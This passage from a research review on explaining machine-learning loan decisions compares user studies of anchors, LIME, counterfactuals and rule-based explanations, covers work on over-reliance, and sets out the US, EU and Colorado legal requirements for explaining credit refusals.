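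Clear conditions also left many people unsatisfied. A sufficient condition for approval can be easy to apply without explaining why the model uses those particular values, and 69 of the 252 said in their comments that they were confused about this, especially when the suggested change was to ask for a larger loan. One wrote that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense".

### Naming the features a model used

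Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, compared rules, attributions and counterfactual explanations in one experiment. Each of the 280 participants judged four people's risk of either obesity or reoffending, saw a model's prediction, and then chose from a list the features they thought the model had used. Each combination of topic, explanation and display had 20 participants, and another 20 for each topic saw no explanation.

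To make the comparison fair, Delaunay presented all three kinds of explanation in the same two formats, stacked bars and bullet points. In one rule, a family history of obesity was enough to predict obesity with 50% confidence. Adding an age between 23 and 26 raised this to 71%, and adding a lack of physical activity raised it to 90%. Each condition had its own bar, whose length showed how much confidence it added, so readers saw something like weights as well as a rule.

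For obesity, half of the participants with rules had a precision of at least 0.9, meaning that at least 90% of the features they chose were in the explanation. Median precision was above 0.5 with attributions and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which were no better than no explanation. People with rules also reported understanding the obesity model better when they saw each explanation. There was no such difference for reoffending, and a questionnaire at the end showed no difference for either topic. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect completion time.

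The task supports a narrower conclusion than Delaunay's claim that these results confirm rules as the most effective way to explain how a model works. Participants didn't have to predict the model's output for anyone new, and they could get a perfect score by copying the features from the explanation. This scoring put counterfactuals at a disadvantage because they listed only the features to change, so participants who reasonably guessed that the model also used others lost marks. In the lending example, someone who read the counterfactual about the default and income and correctly added savings would score lower than someone who added nothing.

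The results show that people read rules as more complete than counterfactuals, since they were less inclined to add features of their own to a rule. Whether this is good depends on the model, because a rule may also omit features that the model uses. Delaunay suggests testing deeper understanding by asking participants to reproduce the model's behaviour on other cases or to answer what-if questions.

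The display format also affected results in this experiment. For obesity, participants given rules or attributions found more of the listed features with text, while those given counterfactuals found more with bars. Some participants given rules still wanted weights, and one asked for more information on "which specific characteristics had the most weighting".

### Shorter conditions and broader ones

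None of these experiments compared a short condition with a longer account of the same decision, which is the most important comparison for testing the proposal. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) come closer in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They recruited 99 people online and taught them three rules about invented properties of flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each rule, participants saw two positive examples with explanations, then classified six new specimens with no explanation to refer to.

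One group saw every fact that the program had used. A cactus, for instance, grew slowly because it had many arms, short height, few spines, flowers, a thick stem and a shape that wasn't leaf-like. For other groups, the researchers shortened or simplified the explanations in two ways:

- Removal left out a fact that didn't help to tell the specimens apart. In their simplified example, a flower needs spiky leaves to have a scent, but every flower in the set has them, so the explanation doesn't mention them.
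- Clustering joined values that had the same effect. A flower that grows in water and a flower that grows in mud both count as needing water, so the explanation says "water or mud" for either.

A fourth group saw explanations with both changes. Clustering improved accuracy, whether or not the researchers also removed facts. Removing facts did not significantly improve accuracy, but people who saw both changes answered faster than those who saw the full explanation or clustering alone. People who saw explanations with only the removal were not significantly faster than those who saw the full explanation. That group had only 15 members, compared with 44 in the group with both changes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

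Both choices also arise with sufficient conditions. Removal depends on which specimens participants will see, just as a lender could omit low savings from a reason if its form never combined a low income with good savings. The shorter explanation would mislead anyone who saw a flower without spiky leaves. Clustering replaces a recorded value with a weaker one that is still enough, such as an income threshold in place of an exact income. Of the two changes, only clustering made people more accurate, but programs that can just keep or drop recorded values can't do it.

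The main limitation is that even the full explanations were short, because the rules were written by hand and each specimen had only six attributes. A full account of a neural network would be much longer. Saribatur and colleagues suggest that the original explanations may have been too simple for removal to reduce errors. A bigger model's explanations would contain much more to remove, so the benefit might be larger.

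Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much more time people need to use longer explanations in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long. Participants used sets of if-then rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. The rules stayed on the screen while they answered.

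| Change to the rule set | Effect on the time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second longer |
| One more item in each line's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds longer |
| One more new concept to apply | About 6 seconds longer |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of defining names for them | 8 to 13 seconds shorter |
| Repeating a condition in one more line | No clear effect |

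The effect of extra lines met the researchers' strict threshold for significance in only one of the two settings. People took more time with longer rules, but none of the changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed.

New concepts slow readers down, which suggests that counting facts is a poor way to estimate reading effort. A lender's condition that mentions a "debt-to-income ratio" may take an applicant longer to use than one with several more facts in familiar words. People were also faster when each line contained a whole combination of conditions than when the combination was given a special name. This fits the success of "water or mud", which groups two values without a new name for the reader to learn.

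The type of question had a larger effect than a few extra lines. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to work out whether a recommendation would still be right after one observation changed than to work out what to recommend in the first place, and they made more mistakes. They had all the rules in front of them, so answering what-if questions takes work even with a full explanation. A lender could spare an applicant much of that work by saying directly what would be enough for approval.

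### Which explanations people like

In the first experiment, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. Many said that applying a rule was easier than combining LIME's weights, particularly when they had more than one explanation. When asked which type of explanation would make them more precise, 24 chose anchors, and the other two were also more precise with anchors.

Other users have been less enthusiastic about anchors. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system reached its prediction. Anchors averaged 5.0 for income records and 3.9 for film reviews, compared with 5.4 and 4.8 for LIME. LIME may have scored higher because the students were rating reasons rather than ease of use. An anchor that is a single word, such as "bittersweet", is easy to apply but gives little sense of why the system made its prediction.

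*Designing Local Model-agnostic Explanation Representations*, from the University of Duisburg-Essen, describes a laboratory study in which researchers worked with users to improve displays of anchors, LIME, SHAP and DiCE for loan decisions. They then recorded where people looked and interviewed them. The researchers found that users don't necessarily prefer simple explanations, and that gender and experience with AI strongly influence preferences. People found some explanations useful only in certain situations. Meza Martínez (2023), in *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, presents the same study, in which participants also ranked the displays and rated the displays' usefulness and their own satisfaction.

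Preferences are weak evidence about effort or understanding. Hase and Bansal found no sign that students did better with explanations they rated more highly, although they could not rule out a small effect. Delaunay found no correlation between how well people thought they understood a model and how accurately they identified the features in its explanations. Saribatur and colleagues found that people who were faster or more accurate with simplified explanations didn't rate them as more useful.

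VanNostrand and colleagues found that people who felt they understood the model got more questions right. But their analysis combined both groups, and people with ranges scored higher on both felt understanding and correct answers, so the result doesn't show that individuals could judge their own understanding. Lage and colleagues found that people rated longer rule sets as harder to use, which matched their response times. They add that online workers have a reason to dislike slow tasks because finishing sooner raises their hourly pay.

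There is also some evidence that people learn more from fuller explanations. Lage and colleagues cite a study in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people form an accurate picture of how it worked. Someone who wants to understand the system may reasonably prefer a longer explanation, even if a short rule would be quicker to apply to the next case.

### Sufficiency, brevity or the if-then form

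An anchor differs from a LIME list in at least three ways. It is sufficient for the prediction, it may be shorter, and it is written as a rule. The 26 students could have benefited from any of these. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the difference in length, since LIME lists had at most five terms and anchors had one to five, but they couldn't separate the effect of the rule's form from the effect of its sufficiency. The other experiments hold more of these properties constant.

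| Comparison | What differed | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor or LIME list | Sufficiency, form and sometimes length | Depends on how skipped cases count | Anchors faster |
| Ranges or a single point | How many cases the condition covers | Ranges much better | No clear difference |
| Clustered or separate values | How many cases the condition covers | Clustering better | No clear difference |
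| With or without removal, when values are clustered | Length | No clear difference | Shorter faster |
| Few or many lines of rules | Length | No clear difference | Fewer lines faster |

In these results, shorter explanations saved time and broader conditions improved accuracy. The explanations with ranges and those with single points listed the same four features and used the same displays, so neither the number of facts nor the form of a rule can explain why people did better with ranges. Broader conditions may also save time, but a range has two numbers to read instead of one, which could cancel out the benefit.

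These experiments compare broad sufficient conditions with narrow ones. A single point is also sufficient for approval, because an application that matches all four values will be approved, but it covers only one application. The explanation that mentions only "water" is likewise sufficient for the flower in question. The experiments therefore don't test whether people do better with a sufficient condition than with an equally short explanation that isn't sufficient.

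The evidence about the form of explanations is even weaker. The students' comments suggest that they found rules easier because they didn't have to add up weights. This could explain why they were faster with anchors than with LIME lists of similar length, but they may also have been faster because answering "I don't know" is quick. In the experiment with 213 users of an optimisation program, rules didn't reduce reported workload significantly more than other formats.

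Researchers could use the lending model to make the missing comparison. One group would read "If an applicant has a past default, the model refuses", and another would read "If an applicant has a low income, the model refuses", although the model refuses only three-quarters of low-income applicants. The two rules are equally short and apply to equally many people, so any difference in accuracy would come from the first rule being sufficient and the second not. A third group would see only the words "past default". Everyone would have to predict every case, and the researchers would time the cases that the explanation covers separately from the rest. If the third group did as well as the first, lenders could concentrate on which facts to cite rather than on how to word the rule.

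## Experiments on misreading and over-reliance

Someone who reads that the model refuses everyone with a past default can predict the next refusal correctly and still misunderstand the model, for example by believing that savings never matter. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested for such mistakes among 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that predict a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI).

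Everyone saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and a different patient:

- feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall;
- a decision surface, a map of how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed;
- a counterfactual, which gave a glucose level and a BMI that would have changed the prediction;
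- the model itself, as either a formula or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". After the counterfactual, for example, the statement that couldn't be judged was that BMI and glucose had influenced this person's result more than any other factor. The counterfactual includes both measurements but doesn't rank them against the rest.

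| Explanation | Right about what it stated | Right about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' regression. Guessing at random among three answers would be right 33% of the time, and people did worse than that with every explanation except the counterfactual. Average accuracy fell from 64% on statements the explanation settled to about 28% on those it left open, but average confidence fell only from 72 to 67 on a scale of 100. With feature importance and with the model itself, people who wrongly read something into the explanation were significantly more confident than those who saw that it was missing. People who did well on the settled statements were no better at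 the open ones.

The test's design may explain part of this. Participants chose "cannot infer" for about two of the eight statements, although it was right for four, perhaps because people taking a quiz expect every question to have an answer. Some statements also agreed with common knowledge. One was that raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, which a participant could have marked true without consulting the chart.

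Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The table supports this only loosely, because it covers four kinds of explanation and each was tested with its own statements, which may not have been equally hard. Participants also rated the counterfactual as the least detailed of the four. This may have protected them from misreading it, since people who notice that an explanation lacks detail have a reason not to read more into it.

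### Taking "enough" for "required"

None of the four explanations was a sufficient condition. The counterfactual and the decision surface are the closest, because each mentions only two features. Participants tended to assume that those two features were the most important, and readers of a sufficient condition could easily do the same. If the lender cited low income and low savings, our applicant might think that these mattered most, although the past default has a larger Shapley value than either.

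A reader might also mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one. In conversation, "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn" usually implies that I won't pay you otherwise. An applicant could likewise read "the model refuses everyone who has a past default" to mean that people without one get their loans. Researchers could test this conjecture in Xuan's format by showing people the lender's letter and asking whether it is true, false or impossible to infer that the model approves applicants with no past default.

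The letter could include a warning about what the explanation leaves out. Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every omission, and suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual with feature importance, though they haven't tested this. A warning may be more workable for a sufficient condition, because one omission causes much of the misreading. The short sentence "The model also refuses some people who have no past default" would correct it directly.

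In the 2013 experiment that Lage and colleagues cite, Todd Kulesza and co-authors studied omission in a different setting, a recommendation system. They varied how accurately the explanations described the system (soundness) and how much of it they described (completeness), and found a benefit from completeness. An exact sufficient condition is perfectly sound but very incomplete, so this finding counts against using one to give people an accurate picture of the system. The finding matters less for a reader who only wants to know what happened in one case.

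### When people check an answer

Misreading an explanation does more harm when people then act on the model's answer. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from an AI system. Most earlier experiments found that explanations left over-reliance unchanged or increased it, although they should reduce it, since a bad reason can reveal that an answer is wrong.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute this to the effort that checking takes. People can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or they can work through the task themselves or check the answer. They choose by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain from being right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. In one earlier experiment, an AI system estimated the calories in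 a photographed meal and explained the total by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list was about as much work as estimating the meal, so people had little reason to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a line drawn through the maze to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would find the mistake.

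| Change | Size of maze | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| A medium maze instead of a small one, with no explanation | 25 × 25 instead of 10 × 10 | More |
| Adding the line | Small or medium | No clear difference |
| Adding the line | Large (50 × 50) | Less |
| Written directions instead of the line | Medium or large | More |
| Colouring the line blue after it crosses a wall | Large | Less |
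| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each right answer | Large | Less |

The written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) described the same path as the line, but people who had them relied on wrong suggestions as much as people with no explanation, because the directions took too much work to use. This is good evidence that the effort an explanation demands affects whether people use it, which is a premise of the argument for sufficient conditions.

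Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. Another version ended the line at the wall. It still reduced over-reliance compared with giving no explanation, because people didn't need the rest of the path once they could see the error.

The last study measured effort by how much pay people would give up to avoid it. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze without an explanation for full pay and solving one with an explanation for less. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the line than for the written directions, a difference of just under two cents. The sums are tiny, but few other experiments measure effort this way.

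The researchers had expected the line to reduce over-reliance in medium mazes too, but it didn't. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but it would be easier to test if researchers first measured how much effort each task takes and used that to predict where explanations would start to help.

### Checking the answer or predicting the model

An explanation of a maze solution can prove that the solution is correct, because a line from the start to an exit that crosses no wall shows that the exit is right, whatever program drew the line. A sufficient condition proves only that the model gives a certain output. A loan officer who learns that the model refuses everyone with a past default can be certain that it will refuse an applicant who has one, but may know no more than before about whether that applicant would repay.

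Suppose two applicants have past defaults, but only one would repay a loan. The model refuses both, and the lender explains both refusals in the same words. That explanation gives an officer no reason to overrule the mistaken refusal and uphold the other. To tell the two cases apart, the officer would have to read the rest of both files, which a short explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

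A sufficient condition does make some checks quicker. The officer can check whether the default really belongs to this applicant instead of verifying every entry in the file. If the condition is exact, errors in the other entries could not have changed the decision, so the officer can ignore them when checking whether bad data caused the refusal. The officer can also judge whether the reason is sensible. In image classification, for example, fingers are a poor reason for labelling a photograph "tench", and anyone who reads that reason will trust the label less.

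The lender could also tell officers how often past borrowers who met the condition repaid their loans. Officers would then know how likely a refusal under this rule is to be a mistake, which they can't learn from the rule and its precision alone.

Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their account remains untested for explanations that highlight the words or image patches behind a prediction, since these give incomplete information about the model. They add that explanations such as SHAP's don't necessarily show users whether a prediction is correct. Anchors don't necessarily show this either.

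### Decisions with anchors

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested whether anchors improve decisions. They recruited 300 people online. Half judged whether people described in census records had high incomes, and half judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Within each half, a third worked alone, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an anchor. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after each.

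On the income task, people who saw predictions were more accurate than those who worked alone, but adding an anchor made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, neither the predictions nor the anchors helped. People followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of its mistakes, but the anchors didn't improve it. The anchors also didn't make people significantly more confident or slower.

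The models were right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending, and a participant could have matched them by accepting every prediction. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the model. Of those 14, ten saw no anchors and four did. These numbers are too small to show that anchors do harm, but there is no sign here that anchors help.

This result is compatible with the experiment by Ribeiro and his co-authors, because the participants had different tasks. In that experiment, students had to work out what the model would predict, and they did so faster, and often more accurately, with anchors. Alufaisan and colleagues told their participants what the model had predicted and asked whether it was true. An anchor's main use is to help people predict the model's output, which these participants already had.

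The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence against anchors. It had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but perhaps too few to detect a small benefit. Many people may also have ignored the anchors. Of the 100 who saw them, 34 mentioned the AI when explaining their decisions, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw predictions alone. The cost-benefit account would explain this, because people can quickly judge a record with a dozen facts or fewer without help.

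### Explanations in prose, rules and ranges

Some of the same researchers have since tested explanations written by a language model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people predictions from GPT-4o, an older model, about incomes and whether students had passed a course. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy, but they led people to follow the model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

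*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit from explanations in ordinary language. They raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, and the overall effect was barely statistically significant. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that was not significant. The gain therefore seems to have come from people accepting good advice more readily. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

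Neither experiment used sufficient conditions, and a fluent paragraph may persuade people in ways that a bare rule does not. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) included rules and came closer to the lending example. Its 179 participants judged four applications to a Dutch lender, before and after seeing an explanation, which was a rule, a list of important features or a counterfactual. The model was wrong about two of the four applications, so anyone who always agreed with it would score half, which makes the design good for separating reliance from judgement. The researchers told some participants that the model was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate. Both this figure and the style of explanation had significant effects. But with only four cases each, one lucky answer changes a person's score by 25 percentage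 points.

Chae and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on stock trading, in which rules and lists of important features both improved people's performance, but only when the AI was highly accurate. We should expect this if explanations mainly encourage people to agree with the AI, because agreeing helps only when the AI is usually right.

Ranges helped people predict a loan model's output in the experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, but had mixed results when people had to estimate house prices. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) showed 236 people a model's house valuations. Some participants also saw how a house would have to differ for the model to value it €50,000 lower, either as a single altered house or as a range for each feature. Others saw feature importance scores or no explanation.

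People who saw the ranges along with the valuation estimated the true price better than those with no explanation. The other two kinds of explanation didn't significantly improve estimates, but the three kinds didn't differ significantly from one another, so the evidence that ranges are better than single points is weak. In the next part, participants first estimated both the true price and the model's valuation without seeing the valuation or an explanation. Those who had been learning from ranges did no better than anyone else. VanNostrand's participants could consult the ranges while they answered, which probably explains much of the difference.

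In the final part, participants chose for each house whether to use the model's valuation or their own. Those who had seen ranges chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanation, provided they had all the facts about the house. Röber and colleagues treat this as a sign of trust. Choosing the model was probably sensible on average, since people's own estimates tended to be worse. But the researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, so we can't tell whether the ranges would have made people just as willing to follow a bad model.

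### In a lender's office

Most participants in these experiments saw only the record that the model had used, or part of it, so they could improve on its predictions only by weighing the facts better. A loan officer, by contrast, may know something that isn't in the record, such as that an applicant defaulted during an illness and has since recovered. A short reason could then be valuable because it would show the officer which part of the record this knowledge bears on. An experiment could test this by giving people one relevant fact that the model didn't have and seeing whether a sufficient condition helps them recognise when to use it.

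Feedback is also much better in the laboratory. Alufaisan's participants learned after every case whether they had been right, but a lender seldom finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. Loan officers could keep accepting a model's mistaken refusals for years without seeing evidence of the mistakes.

Higher stakes might make officers more careful than people who earn a few cents for each maze, although Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to serious decisions. A full queue of applications would make officers less careful, and so would an accurate model, because an officer gains less from each check when the model makes fewer mistakes.

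The applicant has to decide whether to dispute the default, save more, apply again or try another lender, not whether to accept the model's answer. None of these experiments measured such choices. Measuring them would mean following real applicants for months after the letter arrives to find out what they did because of it.

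## What courts and regulators ask of explanations

In many places, the law specifies some of what a lender must tell rejected applicants. Legislators and courts made these rules for the people affected by a decision, so the rules are good evidence of what officials think those people need, though they don't show whether applicants understand the letters they get.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

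In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give applicants who are refused credit a right to know the reasons. Regulation B requires the lender's statement to be specific and to give the principal reason or reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

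The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the regulator responsible for these rules. In its official interpretation, it sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common reasons, but ticking the nearest one is not enough. A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

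An accurate reason may still tell the applicant very little. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short. Our lender could likewise write "past default" without disclosing its rule.

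### Refusals by complex models

In May 2022, the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons for refusing credit. A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with lenders that use AI but tick reasons on the sample form that don't accurately describe the refusal. *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), a post on the law blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, objected that the second circular demanded far more detail than the form's own entries, such as "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others".

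The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the Bureau repeated the 2022 message in a new circular in May 2026. Lenders must give the same reasons with or without the circulars, because the duty comes from the Act and the regulation and has no exception for complex models.

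The Bureau also amended Regulation B in 2026. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One abolishes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations are challenging the amendments in court. If the change survives, applicants who learn that their postcode counted against them may be able to do less with that information.

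Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when banks must show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes. All the data together is always a sufficient condition. It is a long one, but it lets applicants find errors in entries that the bank would never have cited.

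### Do principal reasons have to be sufficient?

According to Barocas and colleagues, the official interpretation suggests two ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.

We can try this on the lending model by turning it into a scoring system. An applicant gets two points for having no past default, one for an adequate income and one for adequate savings, and needs three to pass. This system approves the same people as the original model. If each problem again affects half of all applicants, independently of the others, both methods pick out the same factors.

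| Applicant's problems | Factors below average | Exact sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Past default, low income, low savings | Default, income, savings | {past default}; {low income, low savings} |
| Past default, low income | Default, income | {past default} |
| Low income, low savings | Income, savings | {low income, low savings} |

The below-average factors match the sufficient reason only for the applicant with low income and low savings. The applicant with all three problems would get a list of three factors that doesn't show the default was enough for a refusal by itself. For the applicant with a past default and a low income, the list would include income, which made no difference because their savings were adequate. The lender could avoid this by reporting only the largest shortfall, but then someone with low income and low savings would learn only one of the two reasons for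 the refusal.

The advice to give no more than four reasons can also make a notice insufficient. Suppose another lender scores ten factors at one point each and requires six points. An applicant with only two points has eight failings, and any five of them guarantee a refusal. Four don't, because someone with the same four failings could still earn the other six points. A notice with four reasons would be accurate and follow the Bureau's advice, but it would not be strictly sufficient. If each of the other six factors independently had an even chance of earning a point, only one in 64 people with those four failings would pass, so the four reasons would have a precision of about 98%.

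A sufficient condition may also fail to meet the legal standard. Lenders must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for a refusal. Barocas and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the regulation clearly defines "principal". But a letter that cited only our applicant's past default might break this rule, since low income and low savings would have led to refusal even without the default.

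### What lenders send

The evidence on how lenders comply is mostly anecdotal. Barocas and colleagues say that lenders keep to four reasons in practice, but that it is unclear whether they use either of the official methods to choose them. In Bankers Compliance's *Regulation B*, an adviser reports generally telling clients to disclose every reason, though they may stop at four. The adviser also wants the reasons to show what the applicant would need to fix to qualify in future, which is closer to a counterfactual explanation than the regulation requires.

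Another compliance specialist, Witmer, reports in *Adverse action reason too vague* often seeing lenders merge three reasons into one and never hearing of an examiner objecting. Witmer typically sees more problems with the "other" box, where lenders write their own reason. If those problems are common, complex models could make notices worse, because lenders using them are more likely to refuse people for reasons that aren't on the form.

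Enforcement may not correct this. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the campaign group Better Markets complained that a federal bank regulator's AI guidance ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons. Measuring the notices' accuracy would require comparing a sample of them with the models that made the decisions.

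### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

A European case shows what can go wrong when nobody makes that comparison. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, its explanation was short and easy to follow but inconsistent with the refusal. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing.

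CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract.

A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had to disclose to her. That court's own expert had recommended a nearly full account, consisting of her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the account.

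In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, however complex the calculation was. The judges added that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

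They based this on the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. Their reasoning did not involve predicting the model's next decision, which was the task in most of the experiments described earlier.

The judges objected to full accounts that are complex or long. The full account of our lending model is simple and takes only three sentences, so it would probably be the best answer the lender could give. A letter that gives only the sufficient condition, the past default, might be inadequate because it doesn't tell the applicant that the model also used income and savings. The counterfactual answer also omits savings. One more sentence listing the data the model used would fix either letter.

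The remark about different data supports Wachter and colleagues' earlier argument that counterfactual explanations could meet the GDPR's requirements. But the judges said only that a national court could accept such an explanation, and did not require every company to provide one.

They also required a company that wants to protect a trade secret to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An official could therefore check a short explanation against the details behind it. These rules may change, because a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

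### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Article 86, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects a person. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

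Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc describes it as overshadowed by the GDPR. The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should matter most when a loan officer makes the decision and treats the model's output as one of several considerations.

On the text, the right in Article 86 already applies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept 2 August 2026 as the general date of application for the Act and did not postpone Article 86. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk will not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027, so applicants may have difficulty using Article 86 before then.

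The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A private bank that keeps its present scoring model might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 for years.

### Main factors, counterfactuals or sufficient conditions

| Rule | What the applicant should get | Position on a full account |
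|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Specific and accurate principal reasons | Not required, and more than four reasons discouraged |
| GDPR | A concise explanation of the procedure and principles applied | A complex formula or a list of every step is not enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not mentioned |
| Colorado's law | All the data that the AI used | Requires all the inputs, but the reported duties don't include the calculation |

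Regulation B and the GDPR judgment partly support the proposal, because both favor a short explanation over an exhaustive one. But none of these rules requires the facts in an explanation to guarantee the decision, as the proposal does. American law and Article 86 require the main factors, and European judges may accept a counterfactual.

Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons and counterfactuals serve different goals. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most heavily against applicants, and knowing them helps applicants judge whether the decision was fair. Counterfactuals show applicants how to get a different decision, but may omit serious marks against them. Choosing between the two therefore means deciding what applicants are owed, though Barocas and colleagues find that people rarely discuss the choice in those terms.

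They also criticise assumptions that both kinds of explanation share. One is that changing a recorded fact corresponds to a single action. As in Beckers's examples, acting on one fact can alter another. A better-paid job would raise an applicant's income but reset their length of employment. Another is that the data can show how to compare a shortfall in income with one in length of employment. An exact sufficient condition for a refusal needs neither assumption, because it recommends no action and measures no distances. But it also assumes that the model will stay the same, and the lender may have changed its rule about past defaults by the time the applicant reapplies.

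Explanations can also reveal a model that a company wants to keep secret. Barocas and colleagues warn that this risk grows as companies offer more explanations. It is particularly serious for sufficient conditions, because each one is an exact rule that the model follows. If our lender sent one letter citing a past default and another citing low income and low savings, the two together would reveal both grounds on which it refuses people. A lender that wants to protect its model therefore has a reason to write only "past default", which American law allows.
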